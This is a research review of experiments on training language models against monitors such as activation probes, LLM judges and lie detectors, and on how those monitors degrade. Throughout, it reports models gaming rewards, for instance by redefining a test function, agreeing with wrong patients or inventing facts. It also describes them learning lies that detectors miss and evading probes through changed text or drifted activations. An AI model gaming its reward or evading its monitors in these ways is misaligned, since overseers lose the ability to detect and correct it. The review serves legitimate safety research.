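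*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. For one model, the highest success rate, averaged over several defences, was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. For a second model, the difference was 11.5 percentage points. Adaptive attacks take a lot of resources to run, so the researchers used only 40 cases per model, all drawn from those already known to be vulnerable. This obstacle is common, and *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which reports results only from attackers that know the defence they face, says that one defence would have taken too many resources to test this way.

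The choice of test cases can greatly change a monitor's results. In *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested a monitor that reviews the actions of AI agents, using invented examples of agents causing harm. The monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers had generated them. A developer who had tried only the easiest set would have thought the monitor caught almost every successful attack.

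A safeguard can still be useful when most attacks on it succeed, because the success rate doesn't measure how much work the attacks took. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found vulnerabilities in every system the institute tested. But it also compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other.

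### Why an attack on one model can fool another

An attacker can sometimes fool a detector without access to it, because an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, even one with a different design and training data. This is called transfer, and jailbreaks can also transfer between language models.

One explanation is that networks learn patterns that predict the right label but are easy to disturb. Networks trained on similar data learn similar patterns, so the same disturbance affects them all. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) proposes a mechanism inside the network. A network can represent many more concepts than its activations have dimensions, but only if the directions that represent different concepts overlap. Changing one concept then slightly changes others, so an attacker can combine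 many small changes whose side effects all push towards the wrong answer.

The combination that works depends on how the directions overlap, and similar training data tend to produce similar overlaps. In small artificial networks, where the researchers could control the overlap, attack transfer rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of directions became more alike. They also found the predicted structure in attacks on larger image classifiers, but they don't claim that overlap is the only cause of adversarial examples.

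The most detailed measurements of transfer between detectors come from research on deepfakes, which are pictures that AI has generated or manipulated. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors, combining six network designs with two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training images. They altered 2,000 fake images to fool each detector in turn, using two attack methods, and tested the altered images on all the other detectors.

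Attacks transferred better between detectors that had more in common. Sharing the exact network design helped most with one attack method, raising the success rate by 22 percentage points, while sharing the same kind of pretraining helped most with the other, raising it by 21 points. Average success was 7% with the first method and 20% with the second, which makes transfer look like a modest problem.

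But that average is for an attacker who has only one try. Mamede and colleagues also counted how many images could fool a detector if the attacker always used the best available alteration. They excluded alterations made on detectors that had the target's network design or its full set of manipulated training images. That still left 60 or 80 alterations to choose from for each image, and at least one worked 64% of the time. This is an upper limit, because an attacker without access to the target wouldn't know which alteration to use unless they could submit them all and see the verdicts.

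*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that classifiers trained to resist attacks were sensitive to similar changes even when their designs differed. Simple attacks transferred much better among these classifiers than among ordinary ones. Training several monitors against the same attacks could therefore leave them with the same weaknesses.

### Differences that no efficient test can find

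*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that harmful and harmless prompts can differ in total variation distance (TV) even when no efficient filter can tell them apart. The proof uses language models constructed for this purpose, and its main version applies only to filters that run much faster than the model. It doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such a case.

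Extra computing time can sometimes help the defender. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) construct a task on which attackers can defeat every fixed defence trained within a certain budget, but not a defender that does more computation after seeing the input. This task is also artificial. They also note that Tramèr's theorem doesn't cover their setting, in which the attacker may submit any input, not just a slightly altered one.

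### Which lessons apply to training

Training a model against a monitor resembles an adaptive attack, so the monitor's recall on ordinary misbehaviour before training is a poor guide to its recall afterwards. The results on transfer also suggest checking the first monitor with a second one built on a different network and trained on different data, because the same change is less likely to have fooled both.

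The near-total failures of detectors under attack do not show that monitors will fail as badly on trained models, however. Someone attacking an image classifier can run a new search for each image and, with full access, calculate which changes will lower the detector's score. Reinforcement learning usually has only the reward to guide it, and it adjusts one network that has to handle every task, so it may never find an evasion that a determined attacker would. Training that backpropagates through a probe's score, as in one of Wehner and Fritz's methods, is closer to the image attacks.

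Gamed code may leave more for a monitor to find than an altered image does. The alteration to an image only has to fool the network, so it can take any form that does so, while gamed code is limited to forms that pass the visible tests without solving the problem.

A monitor can also benefit from coming after the attack. In most of the image experiments, the detector was fixed before the attack began, whereas a retrained monitor is built after the training it has to check. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) studied a related advantage, in which a detector sees the whole batch of unlabelled test images before it judges any of them. They proved that the amount of training data sufficient for robustness then grows in proportion to a standard measure of the classifiers' complexity. For a detector fixed in advance, the amount in the known guarantee grows exponentially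 with that measure. The proof assumes that the attacker makes only small changes to the images, and the method it describes sometimes finds no suitable classifier.

A practical version achieved 73.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, compared with 66.6% for the best earlier classifier, but its task was easier because it was allowed to reject altered images. A retrained monitor can also learn from ground-truth labels, which these detectors lacked for the test images. It has the advantage of being trained after the model only until someone uses its scores to train the model again.

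## How does training against a monitor wear its signal down?

Wong and colleagues measured how well monitors keep working when training uses their scores. They used three tasks in which a small language model, Qwen3-4B, learns to cheat without being prompted to.

In the coding task, a function called run_tests checks each program. The prompt names the function, and the model can replace it by defining another with the same name. In the medical task, a patient asks a question and suggests an answer that is wrong half the time. The model earns full reward for agreeing with a physician's answer and half for agreeing with a patient who is wrong. In the third task, the model writes short biographies. The reward weights detail twice as heavily as accuracy, and the model learns to invent facts. Over training, its detail score rises from 0.30 to 0.96, while the share of its claims that a reference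 text supports falls from 23% to 11%.

At each step, the model writes 16 answers to each of 16 problems. Training lasts 400 steps, or 200 for the biographies. Wong and colleagues ran each experiment ten times with different random seeds, which also changed the order of the problems. The model writes no chain of thought, so the monitors use its answers or activations. A coding run counts as hacked if hacked answers come to outnumber correct ones, which happened in all ten runs without a monitor.

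One monitor was a probe trained on examples of deception unrelated to coding. The other was a judge, the much larger model Qwen3 235B, with a general description of reward hacking in its prompt. The researchers aimed for a false positive rate of 5%. On actual coding answers, the probe's rate was almost 10%, because they had calibrated it on other data, and its recall was 51%. The judge had a false positive rate of 3.5% and a recall of 67%. Each flag carried a penalty as large as the reward for a correct program, but most runs with either monitor ended in hacking.

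### Two ways to lower a score

A model can get a lower score from a probe by writing something different, which Wong and colleagues call semantic evasion, or by producing different activations for the same text, which they call representation evasion. Semantic evasion exploits errors that the probe already made before training, while representation evasion creates new ones.

The researchers told them apart by running each new answer through both the trained model and a saved copy of the original, then applying the probe to both sets of activations. Any fall in the score on the original model's activations must come from the text. The representation drift is the trained model's score minus the original's. Suppose hacked answers scored 0.8 before training, and a hacked answer written afterwards scores 0.5 on the original model and 0.2 on the trained one. The change in the text then accounts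 for a fall of 0.3, and the drift is −0.3.

In all the runs with a probe penalty, semantic evasion came first. The model began to hack in ways that the probe had always scored low, and drift appeared only after hacking had become the main behaviour. A test of the finished model would show both but not their order. The order matters because a broader test before training might have exposed the probe's existing blind spots, but it could not have measured drift that occurred later.

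The drift was strongest at layer 22 of 36, the layer the probe read. It was weaker at layer 18, absent at layer 9, and slightly reversed at layers 27 and 35.

The judge reads only text, so a model can evade it only through what it writes. In runs without a monitor, 5% of hacked answers included an explanation after the code, compared with 29% in runs with the judge. The judge missed hacks with these explanations slightly more often, but the correlation was only about −0.03, so the explanations alone account for very little of the judge's failure.

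Wong and colleagues suppressed the hacking more effectively with a new probe, trained on examples of the specific hack from three unmonitored runs. When they repeated those runs with the same seeds and the new probe, they saw no hacking and no drift. With seven new seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the activations drifted by an average of −0.32, at least as much as with the original probe (−0.24). A monitor can therefore suppress hacking during training while its own signal deteriorates.

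Another run shows how hard this can be to notice. The researchers had set the probe's threshold so low that it flagged about 60% of answers at the start, all of them harmless. The model never took up hacking, but over 400 steps its activations shifted until the probe flagged almost nothing. This made the probe more accurate on those answers, since every flag had been a false alarm. But on saved examples of hacking from other runs, its recall fell from 89% to 48%. The model's answers would not have revealed the damage. Although this is only one run, it is a good reason to measure drift even when the behaviour looks fine.

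### How strongly to penalize

Wong and colleagues use a quantity called monitor reward dominance to measure how much of the training signal comes from the monitor:

dominance = average over the first 20 steps of |monitor penalty| / (|format reward| + |correctness reward|)

In the coding task, a program earns 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing the tests. Suppose every program in a step compiles and 20% pass, so these rewards average 1.1. If the monitor flags 10% of the answers at a penalty of 3 each, the penalty averages 0.3 and the dominance is 0.27. Hacking is still rare in the first 20 steps, so most of the penalties counted here fall on honest answers.

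The researchers varied the dominance by changing the size of the penalty, the threshold and how the monitor's score was used in training. They compared three methods, which were a fixed penalty per flag (a thresholded penalty), a proportional penalty, which also affects answers below the threshold, and dropping flagged answers, which they call screening.

Take the earlier example of four answers to one problem, with one point for a pass and a maximum penalty of one point, and suppose that the monitor flags scores above 0.5. The last three columns show each answer's reward minus the group's average, so training favours answers with a positive number:

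| Answer | Monitor score | Thresholded penalty | Proportional penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, passes | 0.1 | +0.50 | +0.53 | +0.33 |
| Honest, has a bug | 0.1 | −0.50 | −0.48 | −0.67 |
| Gamed, passes, flagged | 0.9 | −0.50 | −0.28 | dropped |
| Gamed, passes, missed | 0.4 | +0.50 | +0.23 | +0.33 |

Only the proportional penalty favours the honest pass over the gamed answer that the monitor missed, because it rewards every reduction in the monitor's score. That also gives the model more guidance on how to evade the monitor. Under screening, the flagged answer has no effect on the update, so training neither discourages the hack nor directly favours a missed hack over a flagged one.

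The experiments showed this trade-off, but dominance was linked much more clearly to hacking than to drift. Across the set-ups, higher dominance went with fewer hacked runs (a correlation of −0.65) and, in the probe experiments, with more drift (−0.24). The second correlation is negative because drift towards lower scores is negative. In a linear model, dominance would account for about 42% of the variation in hacking but only 6% of the variation in drift. When penalties were small or infrequent, the model learned to hack without needing to evade the monitor, because hacking still yielded enough reward despite the penalties.

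The strongest penalties caused a different failure. With a proportional penalty at twice the reward for a correct program, 40% of runs degenerated into useless answers. When a monitor penalizes most answers in a group and few are correct, an empty or irrelevant answer that escapes the penalty can have the highest reward, and training then makes such answers more common. Wong and colleagues count this as a form of evasion. In the runs that degenerated against a probe, the drift averaged −0.62.

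Screening removed the drift completely when the monitor was a probe, but hacking still emerged through semantic evasion. With the judge, screening brought no benefit. Screening was unreliable even with perfect labels, since the model still hacked in four out of ten runs when the researchers dropped every hacked answer. They counted an answer as a hack only if it replaced the test function *and* failed the real tests. Correct programs that replaced the function therefore stayed in the training data and earned full reward, and replacing it became more common.

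Using easier problems also reduced hacking, without any change to the monitor. When the untrained model could already solve 49% of the problems instead of 20%, only 60% of unmonitored runs hacked, and hacking began about 70 steps later. A model that can solve more problems honestly has less reward to gain from cheating.

Wong and colleagues combined these lessons in the medical and biography tasks, using lower thresholds, easier problems, and either a more capable judge or screening with a probe. In the medical task, hacking fell by about 22 percentage points with the probe and 23 with the judge, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography task, the judge reduced hacking by 86 points and the probe by only 9. That probe had detected 68% of the hallucinations in its training data but caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged.

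### Gradients and frozen copies

How far the activations drift may depend on how training uses the score. Let p(y) be the probability that the model writes an answer y, and s(y) the monitor's score for that answer. The average score is the sum of p(y) × s(y) over all possible answers. When an update makes a small change to the model, the average score changes by:

Σ (change in p(y)) × s(y) + Σ p(y) × (change in s(y))

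*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) splits the training gradient, which determines how the algorithm adjusts each weight in the network, into two sums. The first covers changes in what the model writes. The second covers changes in the score of a given text, which happen when the model represents that text differently. If the algorithm treats the score as a fixed number, as it does with an ordinary reward penalty, the gradient includes only the first sum. If the algorithm also calculates how each weight affects the score, the gradient passes through the monitor and includes both sums, so training acts directly on the activations that the probe reads.

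Activations can still drift when the second sum is left out. The drift that Wong and colleagues found came from ordinary reward penalties, with no gradient through the probe. One plausible explanation is that the activations a probe reads also influence what the model writes, so training that favours low-scoring text can also favour the activations that tend to produce it.

Developers can run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training writes the answer, the copy reads it, and the probe scores the copy's activations. Changes in the trained model's own activations then can't earn reward unless they change the text.

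*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used this arrangement to reduce false claims by Google's language model Gemma-3-12B-IT. Probes pick out claims that may be false, and the model then chooses whether to keep, retract or correct each one. Two more probes use the frozen model's activations to score the retractions and corrections, having been trained to imitate an expensive grader with web search. The full system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer mistakes by itself. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote it, which improved what followed, and 13 came from the corrections themselves.

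Fel and colleagues compared the different arrangements in a number puzzle. Qwen3.5-9B had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it was told not to open a file that contained the target. Under ordinary training, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. The researchers then penalized attempts that a probe scored highly. The probe ran either on the model in training, with or without a gradient through the score, or on a separate frozen model that had its own probe. All three arrangements nearly eliminated the cheating, and honest solutions rose to at least 96%.

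The training methods differed in how much they reduced the original probe's balanced accuracy on saved examples. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless cases left unflagged, so guessing gives 0.5. With a gradient through the score, it fell from 0.98 to 0.57 in 150 updates. With the other methods, it fell only to between 0.87 and 0.90. Even in the worst case, a retrained probe could still recognize the forbidden action.

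These results look better for ordinary reward penalties than those of Wong and colleagues, but the studies used different models, tasks and probes, and cheating disappeared early in one but persisted in most runs of the other. Screening was weak in both studies. When Fel and colleagues removed the attempts that opened the file, cheating stopped in only one of three runs.

In a second experiment, Fel and colleagues trained two language models to give fewer harmful answers. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to about 0.6 within 50 updates when gradients passed through it, but stayed at 0.84 or above when the same probe supplied only a reward. To isolate the cause, they took a training method that relied on a frozen copy of the model and added a gradient through a probe on the live model. That change alone lowered the original probe's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.67 in one model and from 0.84 to 0.74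 in the other. They ran each setting only once, but the effect was consistent.

Freezing the copy protected the probe better than it protected the quality of the answers. On one benchmark, training with a reward from a frozen copy reduced a harmfulness score from about 0.7 to 0.01, while training through a probe left it at 0.16–0.19. But the models trained with the frozen copy also refused 14–20% of safe requests, compared with 2–10% for those trained through a probe. With longer training, the frozen-copy models produced long moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which the copy scored as harmless. Because the copy doesn't change, a model can exploit its blind spots throughout training.

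### When a lie detector produces honesty

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a monitor that affects training only through the labels on the data. They built a dataset of 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply to the same question. In one example, an executive asks a company's chatbot, which has a record of an incident, whether anything unusual has happened. A lie detector, a probe on the original model's activations, helped simulated human labellers choose the better reply.

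The labellers value an undetected lie at 2, the truth at 1 and a detected lie at −1, so training should favour any lie that the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model to predict the labellers' preferences, then used its predictions to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, with reinforcement learning.

The trained model lied in more than 85% of its answers when the detector's recall was below about 70%, and usually told the truth when recall was high. The model seems to have learned which lies the detector would miss. If the detector caught lies at random with probability q, the average reward for lying would be 2(1 − q) − q, or 2 − 3q, and lying would beat the truth only when q was below one third. The shift to mostly truthful answers came at around twice that recall, as one would expect if the model could concentrate on lies that escape detection. The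 detector read the original model's activations, so the trained model must have evaded it through the text alone.

The results also depended on KL regularization, a penalty usually included in this kind of training that grows as the model's answers become less like those of a reference model. With a detector at about 70% recall, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while under a weak one about 90% of answers were undetected lies. At the weakest setting, the lies all followed the same template. The penalty helped only because the reference model was fairly honest. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that developers of the largest models could use such a strong penalty, because training for reasoning tends to use ever weaker ones. Wong and colleagues set their penalty at a hundredth of Cundy and Gleave's default, though the two are hard to compare directly because the rewards differ.

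The training algorithm also affected how often models lied. In direct preference optimization, a model learns from fixed pairs of replies and generates no answers of its own during training. With realistic detectors, models trained this way lied less than 25% of the time. They became somewhat less honest as the detector's recall fell, roughly in line with the share of lies that the labellers preferred. Reinforcement learning lets a model try many answers to the same question and find the ones that fool the detector. With this method, a more accurate reward model generally increased the rate of lying at a given recall, presumably because it reproduced the detector's blind spots more faithfully.

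Cundy and Gleave conclude that training with a lie detector is safest when the detector's recall is above 90%, the training algorithm explores little, regularization towards an honest model is strong, and a separate monitor checks for evasion. They tested one dataset with simulated labellers, so the recall needed to keep a model honest could be quite different in other settings.

### Should developers train on monitors at all?

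Some researchers think that developers should never train against a monitor. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), a long review of the debate over chain-of-thought (CoT) and other monitors, quotes two of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that optimizing against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad ones that are harder to detect. In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "The Most Forbidden Technique". He argued that developers should train only on a model's final output, because they need those tools to find out when the model misbehaves.

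Nanda (2026), who also co-wrote the reward hacking experiments with Qwen3-4B, disagrees in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He argues that all training optimizes some imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and he sees no fundamental reason to accept behaviour as a stand-in but forbid activations. Which is safer depends on facts that nobody has established. Activations might also make some goals much easier to specify. For example, developers want a model to behave well for the right reasons, rather than only because it has recognized a test, but its outputs may look the same either way.

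In a reply reproduced in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Bronson Schoen argues that training on behaviour differs from training on activations in what developers can check afterwards. After training on behaviour, they can still look for bad intentions in the chain of thought, and then in the activations. After training on activations, they may have nothing left to check, so if the bad behaviour disappears, they can't tell whether the model has improved or its activations have become misleading. Schoen also expects AI companies to assume that a useful technique is safe until someone proves otherwise, though he thinks the burden of proof should be reversed.

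Nanda answers that activations offer more than one kind of evidence. If training defeats a simple probe, a more complex probe or a probe for a different concept may still work. He does worry about repeatedly retraining the probe while the model trains, because the model might then learn representations that no probe can easily read.

In a small artificial network, Fel and colleagues repeatedly found and erased the direction in the activations that encoded an unwanted feature. When they did this every 20 or more steps, the network rebuilt the feature in a form that a new linear probe could read. At every 10 or fewer steps, linear probes found almost nothing, although the network still used the feature and a nonlinear probe could read it almost perfectly. These results provide some evidence for both Nanda's worry and his answer to Schoen. In the experiments on harmful answers, though, a new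 linear probe still worked well after researchers trained the model against a probe that they refitted at every update.

The disagreement is partly about how far to trust a few small experiments. Probes have usually remained useful when training used their scores as a plain reward, which supports Nanda's case for more research. But one probe lost almost half its recall in a run where the model behaved perfectly, which is the kind of failure Schoen fears. The researchers could measure that loss only because they had saved examples of hacking from other runs.

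Developers could also use a detector to choose between finished models without training on it. Matt MacDermott gives an example in which 90% of training methods produce misaligned models, meaning models with goals their developers didn't intend. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but models can easily learn to pass it without being aligned. If developers train every model to pass, the test no longer separates aligned models from misaligned ones, and the chance that a given model is aligned stays at 10%. If they instead discard any model that fails and start again with another method, 9% of all attempts produce aligned models that pass and another 9% produce misaligned models that pass. A model that passes then has a 50% chance of being aligned, but developers need five or six attempts, on average, to get one.

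A test becomes less useful if developers use each failure to adjust the next attempt, because they are then slowly optimizing against it. Fel and colleagues note that developers already do something similar whenever they see a model cheating and change its rewards, so a ban on training with monitors wouldn't remove that optimization pressure. Fel and colleagues work at Goodfire, which has been criticized for developing methods of training with monitors, and they accept that nobody yet knows whether their mostly favourable results will hold for the largest models.

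## What stays readable in a model's activations?

Probes can be strong monitors when the model hasn't been trained against them. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compared probes with a language-model monitor on AI agents that sabotage their tasks. With every monitor set to a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe on one large agent flagged more of the steps taken after the sabotage began than the language-model monitor did, by 25 to 28 percentage points. Training a model against a probe can stop that probe from working, but a new probe may still be able to distinguish bad behaviour from good.

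### How to fit a linear probe

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted probes to recognize harmful requests. The examples were 450 prompts in which even the harmless ones contain alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" (A process is a running program.)

Tsatsos first runs each prompt through the model and records the activations after one layer, which for Llama-3.1-8B are 4,096 numbers per token. Averaging these over the last eight tokens turns each prompt into a single point in 4,096 dimensions. Tsatsos then rescales each dimension so that none dominates just because its numbers are large. Finally, logistic regression, a standard statistical method, finds the weights that best predict which prompts are harmful.

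A linear probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and its score measures how far an activation vector lies along that direction. If training moves the vector at right angles to that direction, the score doesn't change, however far the vector moves. The score therefore reflects only one of the many dimensions along which activations can vary.

Suppose a coding model's activations have only two dimensions. Honest answers are centred on (0, 0) and gamed ones on (4, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe fitted to these answers puts all its weight on the first dimension. Training then rotates the line between the two centres. After a rotation of 90°, for example, gamed answers are centred on (0, 4). The frozen probe still looks only at the first dimension:

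| Rotation | Gap that the frozen probe sees | AUROC of frozen probe | AUROC of retrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4.0 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 30° | 3.5 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| 60° | 2.0 | 0.92 | 0.998 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 | 0.998 |

At 90°, the frozen probe does no better than chance, although the two groups are as far apart as before. A retrained probe puts its weight on the second dimension and works as well as the original did.

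If training only rotates a model's activations, some new set of weights reproduces every old linear score exactly, in any number of dimensions. A linear score is the dot product of the weights and the activations, plus a constant, and applying the same rotation to both vectors leaves their dot product unchanged. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives a short proof and adds that any single dimension may become less informative.

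### How far the direction turns

Ordinary training rotates these directions, but often too little to matter. Tsatsos fitted probes to four base models and applied them, unchanged, to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained to imitate the longer reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one had turned by 17° to 35°. Yet the probes' AUROC changed by no more than 0.03 on prompts of the kind they were fitted to, and it never fell by more than 0.015 on a separate set of 2,474 prompts. A 30° turn also does almost no damage in the two-dimensional example.

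For the reasoning models, Tsatsos also measured 38 directions unrelated to safety, and they had rotated by similar amounts. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in accuracy.

Bottman and Oblomkov cite a 2026 study by Nabi, *Beyond Fixed Directions*, which found that a probe refitted after reinforcement learning was as accurate as before but pointed in a different direction. How much activations change direction presumably depends on the training. Tsatsos examined some publicly available models trained by reinforcement learning and found their activations almost identical to those of the base models.

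None of those successor models had been trained to lower a probe's score. When a model is trained against a probe, its activations can move in ways that harm detection much more. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* found that activations rotated and shifted, and that frozen probes failed because the activations crossed the probes' fixed boundaries while the bad behaviour continued.

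Rotation is also easy to overestimate. Wehner and Fritz fitted ten toxicity probes to the same unchanged model, each on a different set of 500 examples. The average cosine similarity between the probes' weights was only 0.25, or an angle of about 75°. With so few examples and so many dimensions, many different directions fit the data about equally well. An apparent rotation between an old probe and a new one therefore means little unless it is compared with the variation among probes fitted to the same model. Tsatsos avoids the problem by comparing average activations on the same prompts rather than the weights of two probes.

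### When a new linear probe fails as well

Fel and colleagues distinguish three ways in which training can defeat a probe. The information can move to a different direction, where a new linear probe will find it. It can disappear from the layer, or it can remain in a form that no linear probe can read.

As an example of a nonlinear form, suppose gamed answers are split equally between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and honest ones equally between (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups are centred on (0, 0), and every linear probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. But multiplying the two coordinates gives 1 for every gamed answer and −1 for every honest one, so a probe that can multiply separates them perfectly. Similarly, Fel and colleagues found that in a network that classifies pictures of birds, two methods of removing unwanted information could still leave traces in how the dimensions varied together, which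 a probe using squares and products could read.

Deleting a probe's direction from a model's activations may not remove the information the probe detects. Researchers often delete this direction and see whether the model gets worse at its task, to test whether it uses the information. *Refit the Probe* (2026) fitted a new probe after the deletion and could still recover the information, even when the researchers had deleted every direction the original probe used. Networks can store the same information in several directions at once, so a frozen probe may fail while the information is still available in other directions.

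When a model can represent the same thing in many ways, an attacker also has more ways to evade a monitor. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) produced obfuscated activations, which look harmless to a monitor while the behaviour continues. This worked against many types of monitor, but the model became less accurate on a harder task, writing database queries.

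### An experiment with toxic comments

Wehner and Fritz used Gemma-3-1B, a small Google language model that had not been trained to behave safely, to test how well probes still work after training. The model responded to toxic comments from online discussions. A separate classifier scored each response, and responses that scored at least 0.5 counted as toxic. Each probe learned to predict these labels from the activations at one layer, averaged over the whole response.

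In one set of experiments, Wehner and Fritz trained the model with direct preference optimization. The original model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 comments. For each comment, they paired the responses with the lowest and highest toxicity scores, and they used most of these pairs to train the model to prefer the lower-scoring one. The scores came from the text classifier in one run, a single probe in another, and the average of ten probes in the last.

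The other set used fine-tuning to teach the model to imitate toxic comments, which normally makes it more toxic. At the same time, a penalty discouraged activations that a probe scored highly, with gradients passing through the probe. When there were ten probes, the researchers cycled through them one at a time.

After training, they tested the probes they had trained against, two held-out probes and two retrained ones. The last three columns show AUROC:

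| Training | Toxic responses | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, text classifier | 11% | none | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
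| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

In the fine-tuning run without a penalty, the probes in the third column played no part in training and serve as a comparison.

Preference training cut the share of toxic responses from 23% to between 11% and 15%. Surprisingly, the probes did worst after the run that used no probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training teaches a model to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. Training on pairs chosen by a probe would therefore encourage the model to keep the features that the probe detects, while training on pairs chosen by a text classifier would not.

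The training method weakens this explanation. The researchers scored all the pairs once, before training, using responses written by the original model. In both probe and classifier training, the model then learned from pairs of texts and wasn't rewarded for how its activations looked. A probe could still have helped by selecting different texts, but the experiment didn't isolate that effect.

Labeling errors are another possible explanation. The text classifier that chose the pairs in the first run also labeled responses as toxic or harmless in the final test. Training against the classifier may have taught the model to write toxic responses that the classifier misses. A probe that correctly gave those responses high scores would then have a lower AUROC, because the classifier would have labeled them harmless. Labels from people, or from a classifier not used in training, would show whether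 this happened.

The retrained probes' 0.770 is also odd, because a linear probe fitted before training reached about 0.866 on the new model. The activations must still have contained at least that much linearly readable information, and the retrained probes evidently failed to learn all of it. They may have had too few toxic examples. If each learned from 500 responses, as the original probes did, about 55 would have been toxic, compared with 115 before training.

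Chance could also account for some of the differences. Wehner and Fritz ran each setting with only one seed and describe the results as noisy. They measured toxicity on 100 responses. If they calculated AUROC on a sample of the same size, the first row would depend on about 11 toxic responses, and its two AUROCs would have standard errors of roughly 0.07 and 0.09. Chance could then easily explain the difference between 0.866 and 0.938. The difference between 0.770 and 0.992 would be harder to explain by chance, but it still comes from a single run of each method.

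Results from a small model are also limited evidence about large ones. In *Telling FIBS*, every probe did far worse on the smallest model of each family. Toxicity is also visible in the text, so a network that has processed a toxic response will probably represent the offensive words somewhere, whatever its training, and a retrained probe only has to find that representation. Dishonesty may not be detectable from the words alone.

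The fine-tuning runs are an even weaker test, because the penalty barely changed the behaviour. It reduced toxic responses from 38% to 35%. Wehner and Fritz tried penalties up to 1,000 times as strong while choosing their method, and the toxicity rate stayed between 32% and 42%. High AUROCs after such training don't show that probes would still work after training that suppressed the behaviour.

### Did using ten probes help?

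Wehner and Fritz conclude that a diverse set of probes adds little, because researchers can retrain a probe afterwards. Their fine-tuning results support this. Retraining raised AUROC from 0.947 to 0.973 when the penalty included one probe. When it included ten, the held-out probes scored slightly lower, at 0.943.

The preference results suggest the opposite. Going from one probe to ten raised the AUROC of the held-out probes from 0.938 to 0.994, so the share of wrongly ordered pairs fell from 6.2% to 0.6%. For retrained probes, that share fell from 7.4% to 0.8%. Retrained probes did no better than held-out probes in any of the three preference runs. If these differences are real, having ten probes helped a great deal and retraining didn't help at all.

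However, the reason may be the amount of data rather than diversity. Ten probes fitted to 500 examples each use 5,000 examples between them, so their average may simply be more accurate than a single probe. In *Telling FIBS*, probes for the three largest models kept improving as the training data grew from 3,000 examples to about 153,000. Comparing the ten probes with one probe fitted to all 5,000 examples would separate the effects of diversity and more data.

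The large angles between the ten probes also leave open whether the probes would make different mistakes, though Wehner and Fritz take the angles as a sign that they would. Weights can differ greatly in directions along which real activations hardly vary, and such differences barely affect the scores. Measuring how often the probes miss the same toxic responses would give better evidence.

### How far can retraining be relied on?

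*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* describes a harder test, in which gradients passed through the probes and training changed behaviour substantially. The researchers used two language models that would comply with harmful requests and a third that sometimes lied under pressure. When they trained the first two against frozen probes, the penalty from the probes fell to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers, scoring above 0.40 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. New probes could still detect harmfulness in these models.

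When the researchers instead updated the probes after every change to the model, the models became less harmful and more honest. They rarely refused outright. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one offered a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Many other answers were garbled. The third model's share of honest answers rose from 47% to between 63% and 75%, depending on the type of probe.

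After this training, the researchers fitted new linear probes. Their AUROC for harmfulness was between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. For dishonesty it was 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training. Fel and colleagues likewise found that retrained linear probes recovered the information in most of their experiments, which included image classifiers and language models with up to 32 billion parameters.

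The researchers calculated the AUROCs for harmfulness by running answers from an existing dataset through the trained models. The AUROCs show that the models still represented harmful text differently from harmless text. A probe fitted to that text might do worse on the harmful answers that a trained model still writes itself, since those are the ones that training failed to remove.

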